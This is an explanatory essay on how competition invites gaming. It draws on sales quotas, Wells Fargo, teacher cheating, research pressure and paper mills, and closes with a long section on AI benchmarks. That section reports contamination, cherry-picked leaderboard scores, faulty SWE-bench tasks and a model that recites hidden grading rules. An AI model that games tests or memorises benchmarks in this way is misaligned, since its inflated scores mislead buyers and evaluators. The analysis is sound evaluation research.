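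The ranking only partly supports the idea that harder-to-game methods choose better. Structured interviews, knowledge tests and work samples all do better than easily faked questionnaires. But a questionnaire about a person's past, scored by which answers have predicted success before, reached 0.38 in the same review, although it also relies on what applicants choose to report. The methods also measure different things, so a structured interview might predict performance better than a questionnaire even if every applicant were honest. Many of the studies tested existing staff, who weren't competing for a job, so the figures may hide much of the harm that gaming does among applicants.

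Candidates can also game interviews. Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) cite research showing that interviewers can barely tell when a candidate is faking, and they note that there are competing theories about whether faking makes interviews less accurate. Candidates on video calls can now also read out answers that an AI model writes during the conversation. In 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would bring back at least one in-person interview, partly to make sure that candidates know the fundamentals.

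Employers can also use AI to make interviews more consistent. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported in 2025 on an experiment in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each of about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Human recruiters then decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Staying a month is a weak measure of skill, but the result doesn't suggest that the AI interviews led recruiters to hire people who couldn't do the work.

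Work samples have a similar weakness if applicants complete them at home, where an AI model can do the task for them. Supervising the test prevents that. But if people in the job use AI every day, a test that bans it may fail to measure part of the skill the employer needs.

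## Records and surveys from workplaces, schools and science

Employers keep records of what their workers do. These records can reveal gaming that nobody would admit to, and they often cover years of work for real pay. But they rarely identify the people who lost a place to someone who gamed, so most studies that use them test only the incentive effect.

### Salespeople and their targets

Companies that sell large software systems usually pay salespeople a commission rate that rises with their sales in the quarter. In an example from Managerial Econ's *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019), the rate is 2% at $100,000 in sales, 5% at $500,000, 8% at $1 million and 25% at $8 million.

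Suppose a saleswoman has two customers who will each pay $550,000, one in March and one in April. Her commission is 5% of everything she sells in a quarter, or 8% if the total reaches $1 million. The two deals fall in different quarters, so she earns $27,500 from each, or $55,000 in total. But if she takes $100,000 off the second price to get that customer to sign in March, she sells exactly $1 million in one quarter and earns $80,000. Her employer loses $100,000 in revenue and pays her $25,000 more.

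Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, looked for gaming by salespeople at a leading software vendor. According to Kwak (2014) in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, the data covered close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. Salespeople accepted significantly lower prices in quarters when closing the deal paid them more, which cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

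A reader with 25 years in the industry told Kwak that executives chasing quarterly figures mainly caused such discounts, because salespeople can rarely take 30% off a price without approval. The executives' focus on quarterly figures may explain why discounts are common at the end of a quarter, but it doesn't easily explain why they depend on the individual salesperson's commission.

Larkin's study is good evidence that incentives led salespeople to exploit the rules. It doesn't show whether the people who timed their deals best were worse at selling. As Kwak points out, the commission might make people work hard enough to cover the loss, so the vendor may even have come out ahead.

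Managers also respond to their own targets. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied sales managers at 244 firms. A manager close to a quota has a personal reason to keep a weak salesperson and lower that person's target. Benson estimated that this motive explained 13% to 15% of the cases in which managers kept poor performers or adjusted their quotas. This is an incentive effect, and probably also causes some displacement, since a weak salesperson keeps a job that might have gone to someone better.

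*The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, by Pierce, provides the strongest evidence from sales, a randomised trial at 294 car dealerships. Some dealerships received their bonuses in advance and had to return the money if they missed their targets, while the others were paid the same amounts afterwards. Paying in advance reduced sales by 5%, or $45 million in revenue over four months, although many behavioural economists would have expected the fear of losing money to increase them.

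Pierce and colleagues attribute this to a stronger incentive to game the bonus scheme. WashU Olin Business School's *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses* (2024) reports that the fall came from whichever of two groups of car models had the smaller bonus. Dealers may have neglected those cars to protect the larger bonus, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model, where workers neglect tasks that aren't measured. The trial supports an incentive effect, but it varied how dealers felt about a reward, not how many rivals they had.

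### When the best seller becomes the manager

*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019), a study of almost 40,000 sales workers at 131 firms, found that firms promoted the wrong people, but not because those people had gamed the system. Someone who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month. Among workers who became managers, however, those with twice the earlier sales were worth 7.5% less as managers, measured by how much they improved their subordinates' sales.

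This pattern could appear even if good salespeople don't generally make bad managers, because firms may promote weaker sellers only when they show exceptional talent for management (an example of Berkson's paradox).

Benson and colleagues looked at people who had only just been promoted. In this group, top sellers were worse managers than weaker sellers, so the firms could have had better managers by promoting fewer top sellers and more weaker ones. Workers who often shared credit for a sale with colleagues tended to become better managers, but the firms were no more likely to promote them.

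This is displacement caused by a poor measure. The promoted workers were good at selling, and there is no sign that they inflated their figures. The firms may still have been reasonable to promote on sales, because the chance of promotion encourages everyone to sell more. A firm that ignored sales might lose more from reduced effort than it gained from better managers.

The firms seem to have understood this trade-off. They gave sales less weight when the new manager would lead a larger team and when they already rewarded good sellers through commission. Microsoft and IBM have long had separate career ladders that let engineers advance without becoming managers.

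### Wells Fargo and other banks

The American bank Wells Fargo is probably the best-known case of employees gaming sales targets. In February 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle investigations into its sales practices. According to the Department of Justice, pressure to meet unrealistic sales goals led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts or products without customers' consent or under false pretences. Many created false records or misused customers' identities. Employees called this "gaming", although much of it was cheating. FDIC OIG's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020) dates the practice from 2002 to 2016.

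In January 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, brought charges against former executives. It alleged that managers checked employees' sales daily or even hourly, threatened to dismiss people who missed their goals, and sometimes did so. An internal investigator had warned in 2004 that employees felt they couldn't reach their goals honestly and feared for their jobs.

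Objecting could also be risky. A Wells Fargo branch manager in Pomona, California, reported that bankers were having accounts opened without customers' knowledge, and the bank later dismissed the manager. In 2017 the Department of Labor ordered the bank to reinstate the manager and pay $577,500. Gaming was risky too, as Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for improper sales practices between 2011 and 2016.

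The bank's independent directors reported in 2017 that misconduct rose as goals became harder to meet and fell after the bank lowered them. This supports the view that the goals encouraged misconduct, although newspaper coverage from 2013 also pressured the bank to stop the practice.

Dismissing honest employees for missing their targets would also raise the share of employees who game the system, if those who game are dismissed less often. Suppose a branch has 50 employees who game and 50 who don't, and in one year it dismisses 10% of the first group for cheating and 30% of the second for poor sales. That leaves 45 who game and 35 who don't, so 56% of the remaining employees game the system. The official findings describe both kinds of dismissal but don't give the rates needed to tell whether employees who gamed the system lasted longer.

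Investigators studied Wells Fargo because gaming had spread there. If 40 banks put the same pressure on their staff and two had a scandal, reports on those two would correctly describe intense pressure, but readers wouldn't learn that the other 38 had the same pressure and no scandal.

After the Wells Fargo scandal, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency reviewed sales practices at more than 40 large and medium-sized banks. In 2018, its then head, Joseph Otting, told Congress that the review had found weaknesses but no systemic problem with employees opening accounts without customers' consent. Sales targets are common in banking, so this suggests that targets alone don't usually lead to gaming on the scale of Wells Fargo. But the review didn't compare how much pressure each bank applied. Wells Fargo may have pushed its staff harder, checked new accounts less carefully, or both.

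### Ruthless people in charge

Another version of the complaint is that organisations promote ruthless people who are better at getting promoted than at doing their jobs. Psychologists have tested this by studying psychopathic traits, such as boldness, impulsiveness and lack of empathy, at levels well below the threshold for a clinical diagnosis.

In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined results from 92 samples and found that psychopathic traits had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader and a weak negative one with being an effective leader. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite, although popular articles had suggested that as many as one in five chief executives is a psychopath.

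Psychologists usually call a correlation of 0.1 small. If psychopathic traits had that correlation with becoming a leader, and 10% of people became leaders, about 13% of people in the top tenth for these traits would become leaders. The average leader would score only 0.18 standard deviations above the population average on psychopathic traits. If the traits also had a correlation of −0.1 with effectiveness, the average leader would be about 0.02 standard deviations less effective as a result, too small a difference for any company to notice.

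The averages combine different results for men and women. Among men, psychopathic traits went with slightly higher ratings for effectiveness and a slightly better chance of becoming a leader. Among women, they went with lower ratings and were largely unrelated to becoming a leader. Harms regards this as a double standard, in which people tolerate behaviour from men that they punish in women. If so, the ratings partly reflect the raters' prejudices, so they are weak evidence of whether ruthless men lead well.

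Some of these traits may also be useful. In an article for SPSP, a society of personality psychologists, Landay and Harms suggest that moderate boldness may help a leader make difficult decisions, while too much recklessness does harm. *Narcissism and Leadership*, a separate meta-analysis, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but were no better or worse at leading. Extraversion explained why they were more likely to become leaders, so people may choose confident, sociable candidates without favouring narcissism itself.

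More recent evidence about ordinary work is less favourable to people with psychopathic traits. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, describes a meta-analysis of 49,350 people by Lenke Roth and Ute-Christine Klehe. People with more psychopathic traits performed their tasks less well and engaged in more behaviour that harmed their employer, such as bullying. These associations came mainly from impulsiveness and hostility, not from the cold, calculating traits usually associated with ruthless executives.

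These results suggest at most a weak selection effect and slight displacement. They don't measure gaming, because a person can be callous and still earn a promotion honestly. They also don't show that ruthless people do better when more candidates compete for each post. Most research on such traits at work also relies on surveys taken at one point in time, as *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?* points out, so holding power may have made some leaders more callous.

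### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

Schools provide clearer evidence of cheating because test papers preserve traces of it. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for Chicago teachers who had altered their pupils' answer sheets. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same correct answers to a block of questions on many sheets, so the researchers looked for classrooms where unusually many pupils gave identical answers to a run of questions, or where pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

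They also looked for scores that jumped one year and fell back the next, since pupils who hadn't learned the material would do worse on the next test. Either sign alone could have an innocent explanation, because good teaching raises scores and pupils who have learned the same topic well may give the same answers. A classroom that showed both signs was much more suspicious.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. The true figure could be higher, because the method would miss a teacher who changed a few scattered answers or quietly gave pupils more time.

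In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national standard in reading, and making pupils in certain grades repeat a year if they scored below a cut-off. Cheating then increased mainly in low-scoring classrooms, where pupils and schools were most at risk. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the increase, because the same policy threatened some classrooms in the city more than others. Jacob and Levitt concluded that cheating responds strongly even to fairly small changes in incentives, and that sharp cut-offs are especially likely to cause it. The eighth win in sumo is a similar cut-off.

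*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes a later check of the method, in which the city retested more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the ordinary test, with other staff in charge of the answer sheets. Scores fell sharply in classrooms the method had flagged for likely cheating, but held up in classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious answers and in classrooms picked at random.

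The retest comes close to the comparison needed to show displacement. A ranking of classrooms by gains would have put both excellent teachers and cheats at the top, and only the retest separated them. A city that gave bonuses based on that ranking would have paid some cheats, but the retest covered only selected classrooms, so we can't use it to estimate their share of the money. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* mentions bonuses of up to $25,000 for teachers in California whose schools made large gains.

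The evidence that competition causes cheating is weaker for school pupils, although education researchers have often blamed it and one prominent book called it perhaps the most "toxic ingredient" in a classroom. Orosz, Farkas and Roland-Lévy (2013), in *Are Competition and Extrinsic Motivation Reliable Predictors of Academic Cheating?*, surveyed 620 Hungarian high school students. Seeing their class as competitive had no significant effect on how much cheating students reported. Wanting to win by any means had a small indirect effect, but guilt about cheating and acceptance of it mattered much more.

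These were students' own reports. Competition may also work differently in a country where cheating is common for other reasons. Orosz and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of students in Eastern Europe cheat, compared with about 5% in Scandinavia. They also cite a study suggesting that a lack of competition had encouraged cheating among Moscow students, because they had little reason not to share answers. Grading students against each other gives them a reason, since helping a classmate puts them at a disadvantage.

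Earlier studies found that students with lower grades cheated more. But successful cheating raises grades, so the link between low ability and cheating may be stronger than those studies suggest.

### The pressure to publish

Universities often judge scientists by how many papers they publish and how often others cite them. In 2017 the engineers Marc Edwards and Siddhartha Roy argued that these rewards and scarce funding had created "hypercompetition" in American research. They warned that scientists would respond by cutting corners, that principled people would leave, and that science might pass a tipping point beyond which dishonesty became normal. Their argument combines an incentive effect with a selection effect, much like the simulations in which poor methods spread. They supported it with trends and examples but didn't test whether scientists under more pressure behaved worse.

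Daniele Fanelli, who studies research misconduct, has tried several times to test whether pressure to publish biases research. In his first test, in 2010, he examined 1,316 papers by US-based authors and found that those from states where academics published more per person were more likely to report support for their hypothesis. He suggested that pressure to publish might explain this, though the more productive states may simply have had better researchers who chose better hypotheses.

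His later results mostly contradicted this. In 2015 Fanelli, Rodrigo Costas and Vincent Larivière compared authors whose papers had been retracted or corrected with other authors in the same journals. Scientists who published a lot, or in prestigious journals, were no more likely to have a paper retracted. Retractions were more likely in countries without policies on misconduct and in countries that paid scientists cash for publishing.

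Retractions are a poor measure of misconduct, because a paper is retracted only if someone finds the problem and the journal acts. A 2019 study by Fanelli, Elisabeth Bik and others largely avoided this weakness. Bik had already searched thousands of papers in one journal for duplicated images, which can be a sign of fabrication. The team compared researchers whose papers contained such images with researchers who had written similar papers without them. Again, they found no clear evidence that pressure to publish leads to misconduct, but cash rewards for papers were associated with a higher rate of suspicious duplication.

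The result for cash is striking because the rewards could be large. In 2016, Chinese universities that paid them offered an average of about $44,000 for a paper in *Nature* or *Science*. However, countries that pay cash differ from others in many ways, including how they train scientists and investigate complaints.

The tests that found no effect are also limited because they mostly infer pressure from how much a scientist publishes, and the scientist under most pressure may have published little and be about to lose a job. In 2016, Fanelli and Larivière questioned whether scientists have responded to pressure by publishing more. They studied more than 40,000 scientists whose careers together spanned over a century. Early-career researchers appeared on more papers than their predecessors had, but they also had more co-authors. When Fanelli and Larivière divided the credit for each paper among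 its authors, output per person had not risen.

In the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, published in 2022, Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues asked researchers directly about pressure and their own conduct. Of the 6,813 who answered, 51% said they had often engaged in at least one questionable practice in the previous three years, such as failing to report flaws in a study. About 8% admitted making up or falsifying data, in answers collected through a randomised-response method like those used in doping surveys.

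In one survey, researchers who felt more pressure to publish were more likely to report frequent questionable practices. A one standard deviation increase in pressure was associated with 22% higher odds, which would raise the proportion reporting such practices from 51% to about 56%. The survey found no clear link between pressure and fabricating data, but researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect fabrication reported less of it.

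This is consistent with incentives encouraging minor gaming, although people who have cut corners may blame pressure afterwards. Only about one in five invited researchers completed the survey. If those who cut corners were less willing to answer, the true rates are higher than those reported.

In 2010 Italy began requiring scientists to reach certain publication or citation counts to qualify for promotion. Alberto Baccini and colleagues reported in 2019 that the share of citations to Italian papers that came from within Italy then rose much faster than the equivalent share in comparable countries. Italian scientists seem to have cited themselves and each other more often. This is an incentive effect, and probably rule exploitation, since few rules forbid citing a colleague's paper.

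None of this shows whether the scientists who win are worse at science. Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi published a more relevant test in 2023. They trained a program on the text of psychology papers that other researchers had tried to replicate, then used it to estimate how likely more than 14,000 other papers were to replicate. The estimates tended to be higher for papers by researchers with more publications and citations. If competition to publish mainly rewarded careless work, those researchers' papers should be less likely to replicate.

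That is evidence against displacement in psychology, but it isn't decisive. The program estimated replicability from a paper's wording and didn't repeat any experiments. Experienced authors may use wording that the program associates with reliable results. They have also had more time to publish, and the study couldn't include good scientists who left because they published too little.

### Papers for sale

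Some scientists buy authorship of papers that count towards their promotion. The sellers are paper mills, businesses that produce fake or worthless research papers and sell places on the list of authors. A customer can therefore gain a publication without any skill in research.

In 2025 Reese Richardson, Luís Amaral and colleagues estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, while the total number of scientific papers doubled every 15 years. At those rates, suspected fakes would multiply about a hundredfold in a decade, while the whole literature would grow by about 60%. They also found signs of cooperation inside journals. At *PLOS ONE*, a small group of editors handled 1.3% of all articles but 30% of the articles that were later retracted.

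A study published in the *BMJ* in January 2026 suggests that paper mills are already a large problem in some fields. Adrian Barnett and colleagues trained a program to recognise papers whose titles and abstracts resembled those of retracted paper-mill articles. It flagged about 10% of 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, and the yearly share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to about 16% in 2022.

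A flagged paper may be genuine. If the program wrongly flagged 3% of genuine papers, these mistakes would make up more than a quarter of its flags. Authors who aren't fluent in English may also copy standard phrases from other papers. But errors of that size couldn't easily explain the whole increase unless honest authors had also begun to write more like paper mills.

Both studies count papers, but they don't show whether buyers bought the papers because competition had become tougher. Cheaper production and careless journals could also explain the growth. The researchers didn't track which buyers were promoted. A purchased paper must sometimes help someone overtake a better researcher, or buyers would have little reason to pay, but nobody knows how often this happens.

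Doctors in Chinese hospitals have often needed publications for promotion despite having little time for research. Publishing papers is a poor measure of skill at treating patients, so a doctor who cheats by buying a paper and gets promoted may be as good a doctor as a colleague who did the research.

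## Fresh-question retests of AI benchmarks

AI researchers can write new tasks of the same kind as a benchmark's and give them to both high- and low-ranking models, since the low-ranking ones can usually still be tested. This brings them closer to a full comparison than a hospital can get, because a hospital can't easily find out how the doctors it passed over for promotion would have treated its patients.

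### How benchmark scores choose models

A developer usually has several versions of a new model and uses benchmark scores to help decide which to release. Buyers then use published scores to choose between developers. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

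A model's score can rise without the model getting better if the text and code it was trained on include the benchmark's questions or answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident because most benchmarks and much of the training data are on the internet. A retest can therefore show that a score is inflated, but it rarely shows that anyone cheated. Developers can also raise a score by training a model on tasks very similar to the benchmark's, or by testing many versions and publishing the best result.

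Developers also choose the test conditions, such as the tools and time a model gets. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables that four developers published in the same week. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Meta's scores were roughly twice as high, but the models ranked in the same order.

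In a fresh-question retest, researchers write new questions, keeping the types of sources and the grading rules as close to the original as they can, and test every model on both sets. If all the scores fall, the new questions may just be harder. If the models' ranking also stays the same, the old benchmark was still a sound way to pick models, just as the translation agency hired the right people when all 1,000 applicants memorised the novels. Displacement appears as a change in the ranking that is too large to be chance.

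In *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions, then compared it with a better model, GPT-4o mini, on those questions and on 100 new ones.

| Model | Public questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before memorising | 62.5% | 53% |
| Small model after memorising | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

Anyone choosing by the public score would have picked the worse model. But memorising also raised the small model's score on the new questions by 21 points, so only about 16 of the 37.5 points it gained on the public questions came from memory alone. The new questions also seem to have been harder, since the small model scored lower on them even before it memorised anything.

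### Image benchmarks kept their rankings

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the basis of the main contest in image recognition during the 2010s. Statisticians advise against using test data to choose between models, but researchers tested one model after another on the same ImageNet photographs and kept whichever scored best. That should have favoured models that happened to suit those photographs.

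In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and improvements on the old images came with even larger improvements on the new ones. If years of selection had mainly rewarded luck, the latest improvements should have shrunk on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

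Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), looked for the same problem in 120 Kaggle competitions. During a competition, Kaggle scores each entry on one part of the test data and publishes the ranking, so contestants can keep adjusting their entries to raise their scores. A second part, whose scores stay secret until the end, decides the winner. If contestants had fitted their entries too closely to the first part, their public scores would be higher than their final ones.

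In most competitions the two scores matched closely. Even among the top 10% of entries, the excess was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions included one competition with only 90 public test examples and another whose data came from just seven people.

This is more reassuring about honest reuse of a large test than about gaming. Kaggle picks winners by their secret scores, so contestants had no reason to inflate their public scores. AI developers do, because buyers see the public scores.

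Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Kaggle study, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that model rankings replicate surprisingly well from one data set to another, but scores don't. In one test, researchers used ImageNot, a data set of noisy web images that they built to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

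Hardt doesn't claim to have a full explanation, and says researchers got away with poor methods "mostly by sheer luck". But he identifies one condition that has since changed, control over training data. When all contestants train their models on the same photographs, a higher score has to come from a better method.

### Why language models are harder to rank

Language models learn from large amounts of web text, and outsiders rarely know exactly what it included. Hardt warns that a worse model may rank higher because it was better prepared for the test. He also doubts rankings that combine many tasks, because adding a weak model can change the order at the top. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

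*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) proposes giving every model the same preparation for a benchmark before testing it. The researchers trained each of 61 models on the practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks, then tested it. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings agreed. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

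Without the extra training, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time, ignoring ties. With the training, the correlation rose to 0.76, which corresponds to about 88% agreement. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to even out models' preparation without practice questions. This method also brought the rankings on two maths benchmarks closer together.

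So unequal preparation probably explains much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But the models in the 2025 study were fairly small even then, and the method measures how good a model could become after training, which may not be what a buyer wants. Preparing a model well for a task that customers need gives it real skill.

In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular test of school maths. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time showed little sign of having memorised the old ones.

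### Picking the best of many versions

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, much as chess federations rate players. Visitors keep asking new questions, so a model can't do well just by memorising old answers.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could also gain an advantage by testing many versions in private and publishing the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

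Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. Each score is the model's true level plus a chance error, because different visitors vote on each version. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the highest of ten scores averages 1.54 standard errors above the true level, and the highest of 20 averages 1.87.

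Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a model. They scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if these were the usual 95% margins. The table shows the expected gain at that standard error and at a standard error of 5 points, which would require roughly five times as many votes.

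| Identical versions tested | Excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 11 | In points, if the standard error is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

A gain of 17 points can put a weaker model ahead of a better one. Suppose one developer submits ten versions, each with a true level of 1200, and a rival submits a single model with a true level of 1210. If each score has a standard error of 11, the weaker developer would finish ahead about 70% of the time, compared with 26% if it could submit only one version.

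*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the Arena's operator, LMArena, disputes the criticism and puts the gain at only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. This matches the last row of the table at a standard error of 5. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena points out that those figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary.

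The operators also say that any developer may test multiple versions, and that the effect of luck on a score shrinks as new votes come in. The effect does shrink for a model that stays on the site. It falls by about half if the chosen version receives as many new votes as it had when the developer chose it. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule requiring the site to publish every score permanently.

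Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several critics worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the Arena, and LMArena depends on people trusting its rankings. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address the cherry-picking of scores.

The versions a developer tests are seldom identical, so choosing the top scorer is partly a search for a better model. If the true differences between versions are as large as the chance errors in their scores, half of the winner's expected lead is real. LMArena sees helping developers find their best model as a benefit of testing. But the best model for the Arena is the one its visitors like most, which may not be the most useful one. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation ranked second on the Arena, but Meta's public version later ranked far lower.

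### The fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests programming by giving a model a real problem report from an open-source software project and asking for a fix. A fix counts as working if it passes the project's own automatic tests. Some tasks were unfair, so in August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked. AI developers soon made it the standard measure of coding ability in their launch announcements.

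In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and urged others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its older models had often failed. The audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used a different name.

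That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to tell better models apart.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. In one case, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the task didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced that option.

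Contamination helps a model more on faulty tasks. If a test requires a name that the task never states, the benchmark rewards memory over skill, because an excellent programmer who has never seen the original fix will fail and a model that has memorised it may pass.

The audit found contamination in models from three competing developers but gave no corrected ranking, so it can't show whether any of them gained more than the others and doesn't establish displacement. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that OpenAI might also have a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better. But other researchers share OpenAI's doubts, and the research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

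OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Within eight months, the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks and blocked internet access so that models couldn't look up the fixes. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. Current models can therefore do nearly all of this work without looking up the answers, although they may remember some of the fixes because the tasks come from public software.

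### Whether the order changes

SWE-Bench Pro V2 reuses old tasks, so it can't separate skill from memory, but it does show that a ranking can depend on which tasks count. Dan and colleagues tested 11 systems on all 642 tasks and picked out a harder subset of 51. The top two and bottom two systems were the same on both. But Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set (94.9% against 93.2%) and much lower on the harder tasks (58.8% against 88.2%). When most models can solve most of the tasks, the few difficult ones give a better idea of which model is stronger, even if nobody has gamed the benchmark.

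Changing familiar tasks gives a more direct check on gaming. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated a test called MaxxBench, in which researchers had altered 89 programming tasks from a popular benchmark, for example by requiring lowercase file names. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both original scores were probably inflated, unless the altered tasks were harder. Kimi still led, but its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5.

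The same researchers also looked for signs that models had learned hidden grading rules. One task asked for music in the style of a Bach chorale, and its hidden tests checked that each of the four voices stayed within a set range. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges, though the instructions contained none of them. While solving tasks normally, it stated likely hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. A buyer comparing the two models on this benchmark might therefore mistake some of the newer one's memorization for improved skill.

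The rankings changed most in the study's comparison of four base models, which developers have trained on general text but not yet turned into assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write other questions from the same tests word for word, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of one programming benchmark, including a spelling mistake in the original.

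The researchers then recalculated the average score over 20 benchmarks, counting every question that a model had reproduced in this way as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first to last, but this method assumes it would otherwise have failed every question it had seen, which is too harsh. On OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, ERNIE scored 98.6% overall and had 85.4% of the questions in memory. Its adjusted score of 14.2% means it got about 97% of the other questions right. On GSM8K, it got about 86% of the questions it hadn't seen right, compared with 91% overall.

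ERNIE may still be good at these questions, or it may have seen the rest of them too without reciting them. Researchers would have to test all four models on new questions to find out which. Until then, neither ERNIE's first place nor its last place is established.

These studies make it likely that contamination let some models outrank more capable ones, though only the deliberate experiment with the small model demonstrates this with new questions. None of the studies varied how intensely developers competed. Researchers competed hard on ImageNet for years without spoiling its rankings, so competition alone doesn't seem to be enough to distort a benchmark. It probably matters more that today's developers can train on almost anything and rarely have to disclose what they used.

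### Audit trails, private tests and real work

Ganhotra proposes that leaderboards be published only with an audit trail that records how people checked the tasks, which requirements the tests left unstated, what the organisers did about contamination and how models scored on any cleaner subset. With one, buyers could have discounted SWE-bench Verified scores much earlier. But an audit trail helps only the people who read it, and finding a fault doesn't correct the ranking.

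The rule would matter most for developers' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI gave no scores for rivals' models and didn't disclose what the test contained, so nobody outside the company could check the figure.

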